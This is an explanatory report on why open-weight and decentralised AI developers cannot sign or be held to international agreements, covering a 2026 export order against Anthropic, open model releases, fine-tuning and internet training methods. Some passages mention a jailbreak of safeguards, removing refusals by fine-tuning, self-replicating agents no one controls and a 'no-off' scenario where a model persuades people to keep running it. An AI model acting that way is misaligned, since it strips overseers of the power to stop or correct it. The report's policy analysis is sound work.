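# Open-source AI developers as parties that cannot sign international agreements

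## Who are these developers, and why can they not sign an agreement?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between governments about what they, and the companies and people under their law, will build, publish or leave alone. Companies also make promises to governments and to each other. Either kind of promise needs someone who can make it and answer for breaking it. Many capable AI models have no such person or organization behind them once their makers have published them. Anyone may download such a model, change it and pass it on, and those who do include firms, a city government and hobbyists working under pseudonyms. Other developers train models jointly over the internet, on computers that strangers contribute. No organization represents all these people, so a government that wants an agreement with them has nobody to negotiate with or hold to it.

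### Two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and his published log shows the first refusal at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived (Willison 2026).

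The government acted because it believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The order's legal basis was also shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something it used to do freely. The article also questions whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Whatever its legal merits, the order worked because the department could send it to a single company.

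The department took eighteen days to reverse the controls. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reported that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow* quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and tell the government about malicious use.

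While the two Claude models were unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release to the day after the order, but that is true of only one of its two steps. According to Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Z.ai opened the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the model itself for download on 16 June. The download came under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work. In its description of the model, reproduced in Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, Z.ai promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders". Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a deliberate response to Washington. Lambert also thinks Z.ai was exploiting the mood, but he links that mood to researchers' complaints about Anthropic's safeguards. Such a model cannot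 be trained in a few days, so at most the timing and the slogan were a response.

Suppose that the Chinese government had sent Z.ai, on 17 June, the same order that Anthropic received. The government could easily have found Z.ai, which Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) describes as a publicly listed Beijing company that grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University. Z.ai could have closed its paid service and deleted the files it had posted, but not the copies that other people had already made. An American or European firm in its place would have had the same problem.

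GLM-5.2 is a weaker model than Mythos 5, so the two cases differ in what was at stake. The gap in ability may not last. Lambert judges GLM-5.2 the first open model that feels right as a general agent in coding tools. He puts it 204 days behind Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model he uses as the standard for that ability.

### From the releaser to a hobbyist's copy

Anthropic could shut off access to its model and Z.ai could not, because Z.ai had released its model's weights and Anthropic had not. A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts and answers well. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the whole working model. Users of Fable 5 never receive either. They send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back.

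An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and the releaser is the company or group that first publishes them. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the two terms because many releasers publish the weights but withhold the training data or parts of the code. The weights matter most for control because they are enough to run and alter the model. Some releasers attach conditions of use, but these have limited effect. The paper cites reports that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's licence forbade it.

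Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, put GLM-5.2 on two hosting sites, Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, as The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reported. The chip maker Nvidia also offers the model in its own catalogue, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* carries a notice that the company neither owns nor developed the model. The same files were therefore soon available from several public sources, run by different organizations in different countries.

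A developer who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Z.ai did this to its own product. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base model, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* quotes the company's claim that every improvement came from training done after the base was finished. Outsiders can do the same kind of work with fewer machines and for other purposes, such as removing a model's refusals. They can also cause harm without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues point to a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and standard tests often missed the change.

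Merging takes no training at all. A developer lines up two models that have the same number of weights in the same arrangement and averages them, number by number. Rio de Janeiro's city government supplied a public example in the same week of June. Its technology company, IplanRio, released a model called Rio 3.5 Open, and Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026) reported that, by the official description, the company had made it by further training of Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba. Nex-AGI, a laboratory in Shanghai, objected. Its representative, 00INDEX, in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*, claimed that the weights followed a simple rule:

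Rio weight ≈ 0.6 × Nex weight + 0.4 × Qwen weight

Under that rule, a weight of 1.0 in the Nex model and 0.5 in Qwen becomes 0.8 in Rio's. *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that the city admitted an error. The complaint was about missing credit, and nobody disputed that a Brazilian city could blend two Chinese models and publish the result without asking first.

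A fork is a separate copy that its new owners develop as they choose. Copies of GLM-5.2 soon appeared under other names, including one that an account called Weblake offers on Hugging Face. A volunteer made another, smaller copy because the full model is too large for most private machines. The volunteer compressed the model by storing each weight with less precision, using scripts that a second volunteer, Ubergarm, had written for the previous GLM model. This process starts with a test run on sample text to find the weights where losing precision would harm the model most.

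According to the volunteer's notes, which AlphaNeural (2026) mirrors on another site, the volunteer used the wrong sample text for the first versions. In late July, about six weeks after Z.ai's release, the volunteer rented a large Google cloud machine for five hours, spent two of them on the calculation, and uploaded corrected versions. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, ranged from 2.74 for the most precise version to 4.69 for the most compressed. Z.ai was not involved, and under the MIT licence it had no right to approve or block the work.

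### What a party has to be able to do

A party to an agreement must meet four conditions. It must be able to consent, which for a group means having a person or body whose agreement binds the rest. It must be able to do what it promises. Others must be able to see whether it does, and to penalize it if it does not, for example with a fine, a ban or a lost contract. Anthropic met all four conditions in June. It turned off the models, users could see within hours that it had, and the government had penalties available. The company consented last, by accepting terms that ended the affair, because the original order had not asked for its consent.

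Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, reach a similar list from the side of regulation. They argue that every rule, from a licensing scheme to a criminal penalty, works by telling someone what to do, and that this presupposes four conditions:

- Identifiability: there is a person or organisation to tell.
- Detectability: the authorities can see whether that person or organisation complies.
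- Jurisdiction: some governing body has legitimate authority over it.
- Responsiveness: it can understand the demand and change its behaviour, and the change alters what the AI system does.

The two lists partly overlap. Detectability is the ability to be observed. Responsiveness covers delivery, because it requires that a change by the person changes the system. Sanction requires both identifiability and jurisdiction, because a court has to know whom to punish and have the power to do it. Consent has no counterpart in Hu and Rong's list, because a government does not need the consent of those it regulates. Parties to an agreement do need each other's consent, so scattered developers are harder to sign up than to regulate. A government can fine them one at a time, but it cannot get a signature from them as a group if they have never chosen anyone to sign.

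Hu and Rong name two ways their conditions can fail. One is an accountability gap, in which no one can identify a principal, meaning a person or body that can decide for a project and answer for it. Their AI example is Spore.fun, a set of software agents that run on open models inside sealed hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, pays for its own computing, and creates offspring when the token's market value passes a threshold. Hu and Rong count five generations so far. They take much of this from their own earlier study of the system, and the case is less clear-cut than they suggest, since they also mention the people who first deployed the agents. The gap is clearest for the later generations, which no human decided to create.

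In an incapacitation gap, the principal is known but can no longer change or stop the system. Hu and Rong give the example of a cryptocurrency service that kept running after a court had sentenced its co-founder to prison. Open models offer a clearer example. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft was identifiable, rich and willing to withdraw the model, but deleting it did not remove those copies.

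Incapacitation is the more common of the two gaps for open models, because any popular release produces it. Self-funding agents like those on Spore.fun are rare. Hu and Rong propose building rules into the software protocols these agents run on, a remedy that belongs in the discussion of how communities enforce rules.

### Four groups under one name

Talk of "the open-source community" runs together four groups, and they stand in very different positions when someone asks them for a promise.

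Companies that release their models openly, such as Z.ai and Alibaba, look much like Anthropic until the day of release. They have directors who can sign an agreement and a home state that can punish them. After release, they can no longer fulfil commitments about how the model is used. They can therefore keep a promise not to publish a model, but not a promise to withdraw one they have already published.

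Hosting sites such as Hugging Face are companies too, and can delete what they host, but users can upload copies elsewhere. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai deleted image models that reproduce the faces of real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. Users then organised an archive, and more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

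Downstream modifiers are the people and firms who change published models, from IplanRio to the volunteer with the rented machine. Each can make promises only about their own conduct. Outsiders can observe largely what modifiers choose to publish, because, as Hu and Rong note, some kinds of fine-tuning need only a single graphics processor at home, and no cloud provider need know. There are also too many modifiers to sign up individually. Hugging Face alone held more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, by the count of Özcan and colleagues.

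Decentralised training networks build models on computers that many parties contribute, with no organisation in full control. Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B as examples. The company Prime Intellect further trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, with the help of volunteers' machines around the world. Participants who did not need to trust one another carried out the main training of Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, over the public internet. Such projects still have organisers, who write the software, publish papers and can be sued. Hu and Rong nonetheless warn, following an earlier writer, of a "No-Off Problem", in which nobody acting alone can halt a model that many people train together. Neither project tested this, because its organisers wanted the run to finish.

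| Group | Consent | Deliver | Be observed | Be sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing companies | Yes | Until release | Releases yes, training only in part | Yes, by the home state |
| Hosting sites | Yes | On their own site | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream modifiers | Each person alone, never as a group | For their own copies | Only what they publish | Only those whom a state can identify and reach |
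| Decentralised training networks | Organisers, not contributors | In part: contributors may carry on | Mostly what organisers disclose | Named organisers |

The diffuse developers, meaning downstream modifiers and decentralised training networks, have no common representative and so cannot consent to an agreement. Changing contract law would not fix this, because they have no organisation that could sign. Releasing companies and hosting sites can sign agreements, provided they promise only what they control.

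### Who may sign a treaty

None of the four groups can sign a treaty, and neither can Anthropic. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law and gives every state the capacity to conclude one. Most governments follow its rules even if they have not joined it. International organisations such as the United Nations can also conclude treaties, within the powers their members have given them. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit a country by virtue of their office, while other envoys normally need written authorisation. Companies cannot conclude treaties. In 1952 the International Court of Justice rejected the British government's argument that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was a treaty, and ruled that it was a contract.

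Neither a billion-dollar laboratory nor a hobbyist can sign a treaty, so a treaty reaches both only through the states whose law they live under. The practical difference is in what the state can honestly promise. If the United States had promised other governments in June 2026 that no foreigner would have access to Mythos 5, it could have kept that promise by the end of the evening with one letter. China could have made the same promise about GLM-5.2 only until 16 June. After that date, copies were on machines in other countries, held by people whom the Chinese government could not identify, let alone instruct.

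## How much can scattered developers do without a large company?

People with copies of a published model can run and change it indefinitely. How much an agreement among companies could achieve depends partly on whether scattered developers can also train new models. If they only adapt what companies publish, governments that can regulate those companies also control the supply of future models, but they lose that control if volunteers can train strong models together over the internet. At present scattered developers mostly adapt existing models. Volunteers have trained working models over the internet, but their largest run used about a tenth of the computation used to train the leading open-weight models of early 2026.

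### A few companies supply the models

Developers who publish modified models on Hugging Face build on a fairly small set of originals. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of these originals and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of them and Meta's Llama for 476 million, together about seven in ten. The counts are rough because automated test systems download small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download.

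Most modified versions also descend from a few model families. Hugging Face lets developers label a new model with the model it came from, and Lambert and Brand used these labels to see whose models people were modifying. In February 2026, 69 percent of new modified versions descended from Qwen and 11 percent from Llama. The figures leave out versions with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged for home computers. They also depend on honest labels, and developers sometimes leave out the parent model, as in the dispute over Rio de Janeiro's model.

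The leading supplier has changed twice in just over two years. Mistral, a French company, supplied the base for 57 percent of new modified versions in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024. Qwen had 1 percent in January 2024 but overtook Meta after that peak. Modifiers therefore do not depend on any one company for long, but they do need some company to publish a good model.

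Most of the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. DeepSeek is strongest among the largest models, where it has 47 percent of downloads according to Lambert and Brand. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, released a model in December 2025 that by January handled 27 percent of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Outside China, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Mistral publish weights. By spring 2026, OpenAI's few open models drew more downloads a month than everything Mistral had released.

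Any of these companies can keep its next model to itself. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, both from spring 2026, as available only through their makers' own services. Both companies still publish other models. Long (2024) predicted in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that free releases would end, because a company cannot keep giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Long works for Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training models over the internet, so he has a stake in the prediction. If every company stopped releasing its models, developers would keep the ones they already had, but would fall about a month further behind the closed models every month, less any improvements they made themselves.

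### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. An October 2025 estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average lag at around three months, so open models have stayed a few months behind on this index.

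A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's current score, not how far ahead the best closed model is today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives figures for 17 June 2026 that show the difference. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60.

According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, which may explain part of the difference. Private tests may in turn overstate the gap, according to the post, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosts, some of which may serve a degraded version.

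In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models of known age, but only on the skills needed for cyberattacks. The first test had 70 separate tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

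AISI therefore puts the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have underrated them slightly. The comparison does not show whether open models will soon match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI says made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen.

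Later tests suggest that open models were still some way behind after those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for such tasks when it was released. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when the British and American institutes tested it together. On 16 October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

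A model that is months behind the leading models can still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the repaired versions. The attacks covered six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot add

Downstream modifiers start from models like these and usually fine-tune them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of fine-tuning on a model that volunteers trained over the internet, with scores from before and after. Its makers first trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion more, a little over one percent as many. The fine-tuned version could hold a conversation and work with texts four times as long as before. It also beat two models of similar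 size trained in data centres at following precise instructions.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's broad knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, rose from 67.1 percent to 67.4 percent. Even that gain may not come from the fine-tuning, since the testers gave the fine-tuned version five worked examples and the earlier version none.

Modest fine-tuning usually changes how a model uses what it already knows, for example by teaching it a format, a tone or a specialised task. Teaching it broad new knowledge takes far more text and computation. Anyone who holds published weights can also use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards that the releaser built in.

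Heavier further training can raise ability a good deal, as Z.ai claims for GLM-5.3, but Z.ai is a large company with its own researchers and machines. Developers can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train a 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert and Brand list that version at 24.7 million downloads. Distillation needs a stronger model, so it spreads ability that some company has already created.

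INTELLECT-2 shows how uncertain the gains are when scattered contributors attempt the harder kind of training. Prime Intellect organised the project to improve an existing model's reasoning. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite independent tests in which the new model seemed to do worse than the original. They do not know whether the scattered set-up was to blame, because the same kind of training has had problems elsewhere.

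### Why ordinary training needs fast links

To produce their own base model, scattered developers would have to train one from scratch on machines in different places. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Decentralised training has no coordinator. The two use much the same techniques, but a distributed run has an owner who can sign an agreement and stop the machines.

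Writers often mix up the terms for training across a company's own data centres and training by volunteers over the internet. The headline of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* refers to the first kind. The article quotes researchers who point out that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, which makes them easy to track. This argument does not apply to volunteers.

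In ordinary training, many chips each hold a copy of the model and process different pieces of text. Each chip calculates how to change every weight so that the model predicts that chip's text better. The chips then average these changes, apply the result and start on the next pieces. They do this several times a second, and each time the machines have to send each other a change for every weight.

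Inside a data centre, special cables carry this traffic. Over home connections it would be hopeless, as the calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, and its training took about 235,000 updates. Sending and receiving 32 bits per weight at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, takes about eight days:

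2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

At eight days for each of 235,000 updates, the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

### Working alone, then comparing notes

Researchers get round the slow links by having machines communicate less often and send less each time. The best-known method for communicating less often is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each round has four steps:

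1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy alone on its own share of the text for many small steps.
3. Each one compares its copy with the starting version and sends only the difference.
4. Everyone averages the differences and applies the average to the starting version, so that all copies are identical again.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00. One participant's training moves it to 0.90 and another's to 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so both participants begin the next round with 0.92. If they exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 1/500 as much data.

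The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, which makes the final model worse. According to Epoch AI, eight participants need 1.5 times as much computation as one to get the same result. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre, though nobody has tried training at that scale.

Participants can also compress what they send. For Covenant-72B, participants split each set of differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of those took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, about 146 times smaller. Each participant recorded what it left out and added most of it back in the next round, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

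For a model with 72 billion weights, each participant's update is about 2 gigabytes instead of 288, but they must also download the updates of up to 20 others. At 60 megabits a second, downloading 20 updates would take about an hour and a half per round, compared with 20 minutes of training, so this method still needs much faster connections than most homes have.

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better. A model attempts problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and the trainers adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and a participant can do it alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines produced attempts and, by Epoch AI's account, used four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the model. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger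 model, INTELLECT-3, on centralised machines, although the same method could later work over the internet.

### The runs so far

The table compares the main runs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the standard measure of a training run's size is the total FLOP used. A common estimate for a model of this type is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. That gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1, the same as Epoch AI's figure. The estimates for Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B use the same formula.

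| Run | Organiser | Who could take part | Weights | Training text | Computation | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | Volunteers with verified work | 32 billion | Further training only | No comparable figure | Not tested alongside the others |
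| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Anyone with suitable machines | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% |

Lidin and colleagues, who ran the MMLU tests, also built one of the competing models. Consilience 40B did no better on MMLU than random guessing, which would earn 25 percent. They tested a version from the project's first run, and the project was still going. INTELLECT-1 did worse than the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favorably, estimating that it was about as capable as a small Qwen model that Alibaba had trained with similar computation around the same time. Much of its weakness may therefore come from the size of the run rather than from the slow links.

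Covenant-72B was the first of these runs to reach the level of an ordinary data-centre model. It scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on MMLU, and four points lower on a test of everyday reasoning about what happens next. Meta had trained its model on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since the two models also differ in their data and training recipes. Llama 2 was almost three years old when volunteers matched it in March 2026.

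Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join the run without asking permission, but few people own such hardware, which is built for data centres. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for computing work.

The company Spheroid Labs is working on a design that would require less of each participant. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, split a model into blocks and have each machine train only one, so no machine needs enough memory for the whole model. Their best result came close to that of ordinary training on the same small task. They trained that model on a single chip with a simple text collection, so the result is only weak evidence of whether the method would work for a large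 model over the internet.

### Could they catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training run used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20 times a year, compared with 5 times a year for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that at those rates the gap would close in about five and a half years.

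The latest run suggests slower growth. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than in frontier training. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but they do not support a forecast of twentyfold growth a year.

Epoch AI then asked how much computing power such networks might gather, using two older projects as guides. The first is folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. Interest soared during the coronavirus pandemic, and at its peak the network performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network that kept this up for 100 days would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of the original GPT-4. That is well short of the frontier, but more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight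 model of January 2026. Scattered developers would not have to match OpenAI to replace the companies that now supply their models. Kryś and colleagues warn, however, that simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so the figures do not apply directly.

The second guide is Bitcoin, whose participants own equipment worth about $30 billion. Mining machines cannot train AI models, but Epoch AI estimates that the same sum would pay for a data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and so exceed the frontier of late 2025. Long compares electricity use instead. In 2022 the Bitcoin network used about 17 gigawatts, some 70 times what the 350,000 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. People built that network because it paid them. Long therefore expects that volunteers alone will never be enough, and that a network training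 frontier models would have to give its participants a share in the result.

Together, the two guides imply that the networks of late 2025 could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Epoch AI concludes that such networks are technically able to train at the frontier but unlikely to gather enough machines this decade. It also concludes that rules that rely on monitoring large data centres will miss any models people train outside them, which is relevant to draft treaties with compute thresholds.

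### When nobody can switch it off

Hu and Rong warn of the "no-off problem," which comes from Long. If many participants each run part of a model on their own machines, the model keeps working as long as enough of them stay online to hold all its parts. To stop it, nearly everyone would have to leave at about the same time.

Payment makes this harder, because a useful model earns money for the people who run it. That gives each of them a reason to stay, and newcomers can replace those who leave. Long also considers a model capable enough to persuade people to join, which could keep adding machines after its makers wanted to stop it.

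Outsiders might still be able to sabotage a dangerous run during training by joining the network and sending bad updates at their own expense. The better the network checks contributions, the less they could achieve, and networks have strong reasons to check well, because cheats would otherwise collect rewards for work they had not done. Covenant-72B's organisers already scored contributions, dropped poor ones and limited how far any one participant could push the model. Long thinks that with near-perfect checks, the only remaining option might be physical, such as cutting the network's communications.

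Every training run so far has relied on a central server or organisation. Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, and Covenant-72B, though more open than its predecessors, still fell short in March 2026. A validator, a program that scored the updates, chose whose work counted in each round, and participants exchanged files through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. The organisers changed the training plan when too few people took part and did the fine-tuning themselves. An order to Covenant AI or Cloudflare would probably have interrupted the run. But each participant held a complete copy of the model, so others could have tried to carry on with a new validator. Covenant AI has since published the finished weights, so it can no longer withdraw the model.

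Long nonetheless believes that decentralised training would lower the overall risk from AI, because the public would know how a model had been trained and no single company would control it. In his design the complete weights never leave the network, so nobody could take them away to remove the safeguards, and any change would need the participants' agreement. Such a network would have a way to make decisions that bind its members, which scattered developers now lack. Long described this design but did not build it. Covenant AI, by contrast, published its weights for anyone to download and modify.

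## What happens to an agreement when some developers stay outside it?

Governments and companies can make agreements about AI without the scattered open-source developers, who will then carry on outside them. Economists have studied such outsiders since the 1960s, mostly in pollution and fishing. The damage an outsider does depends on whether the members can punish it and whether a single breach undoes everyone else's efforts.

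### Why large groups do too little

The economist Mancur Olson set out the basic problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A common good, such as clean air, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. Each member would rather let the others contribute. The larger the group, the smaller the share of the benefit each member gets from their own contribution.

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 to whoever takes it and produces benefits worth 100, which the group shares equally. In a group of five, a member who pays for it alone gets back 20 and comes out ahead. In a group of 100, the same member gets back 1 and loses 9, so nobody acts, although the group would gain 90 each time somebody did. Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or rewards that only contributors receive.

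A hobbyist who decides not to publish a model with its safeguards removed is like the member of the large group. The hobbyist alone gives up the downloads and attention, but shares the benefit with everyone alive. The few companies that train the most capable models are closer to the group of five, because each has a large stake in the result and the others notice what it does.

Olson's argument assumes that contributions add up, so each one helps a little. In some cases they combine differently, which changes the problem that outsiders pose.

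### When the least careful participant decides

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared three ways individual efforts can produce a common result. In the ordinary case, the result is the sum of all efforts. For a "weakest-link" good, the smallest effort determines the result, as when each owner along a river maintains one stretch of the flood wall. For a "best-shot" good, only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.

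The economist Scott Barrett applies the same division to countries in *Why Cooperate?*, which has separate chapters on aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on countries' combined effort, so the world can manage without its smallest countries. A review of the book gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because one country with remaining cases could have reinfected the others.

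Barrett devotes a chapter to "mutual restraint", meaning agreements about what states ought not to do. Restraint in AI fits this category, but the effect of outsiders depends on the harm. Every developer who refuses to help with fraud and fake pornography made with open models reduces them a little, and outsiders cancel only part of that gain. Keeping a particular set of weights private is a weakest-link problem, because one person with a copy can release it. Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM 2 failed because a few people had already copied the model, and a single copy would have been enough.

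MIRI, a research institute that has proposed a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, argues that superintelligence is a weakest-link danger, in which a single incautious project outside the treaty could undo the benefit of every member's caution. The argument depends on its view that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. If advanced systems instead cause harm in proportion to how many people misuse them, a single outsider does limited damage and partial agreements are more useful.

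With a weakest-link good, such as a shared wall, an owner has little to gain from shirking when everyone else has done their part. Neglecting the last stretch would lose that owner the whole benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer expected people to free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

That result is less reassuring for AI because it applies to people who want the shared defense to hold. Many open developers think that publishing is good for the world. They see a released model as a best-shot good, which one company can supply to everybody, so they would not think they were neglecting a shared defense.

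### Why threats fail against people without names

Repeated dealings can stop people from cheating even when they want to. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 points and the other loses 1. In a single meeting, cheating earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

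When the players meet repeatedly and can see each other's records, everyone cooperates except against a player who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who cheats gains one point today. In the next round, the opponent cheats and the offender has to cooperate to return to good standing, so the offender loses one point instead of earning one, a difference of two points. A player who is at least 50 percent likely to be around for the next round therefore gains nothing by cheating.

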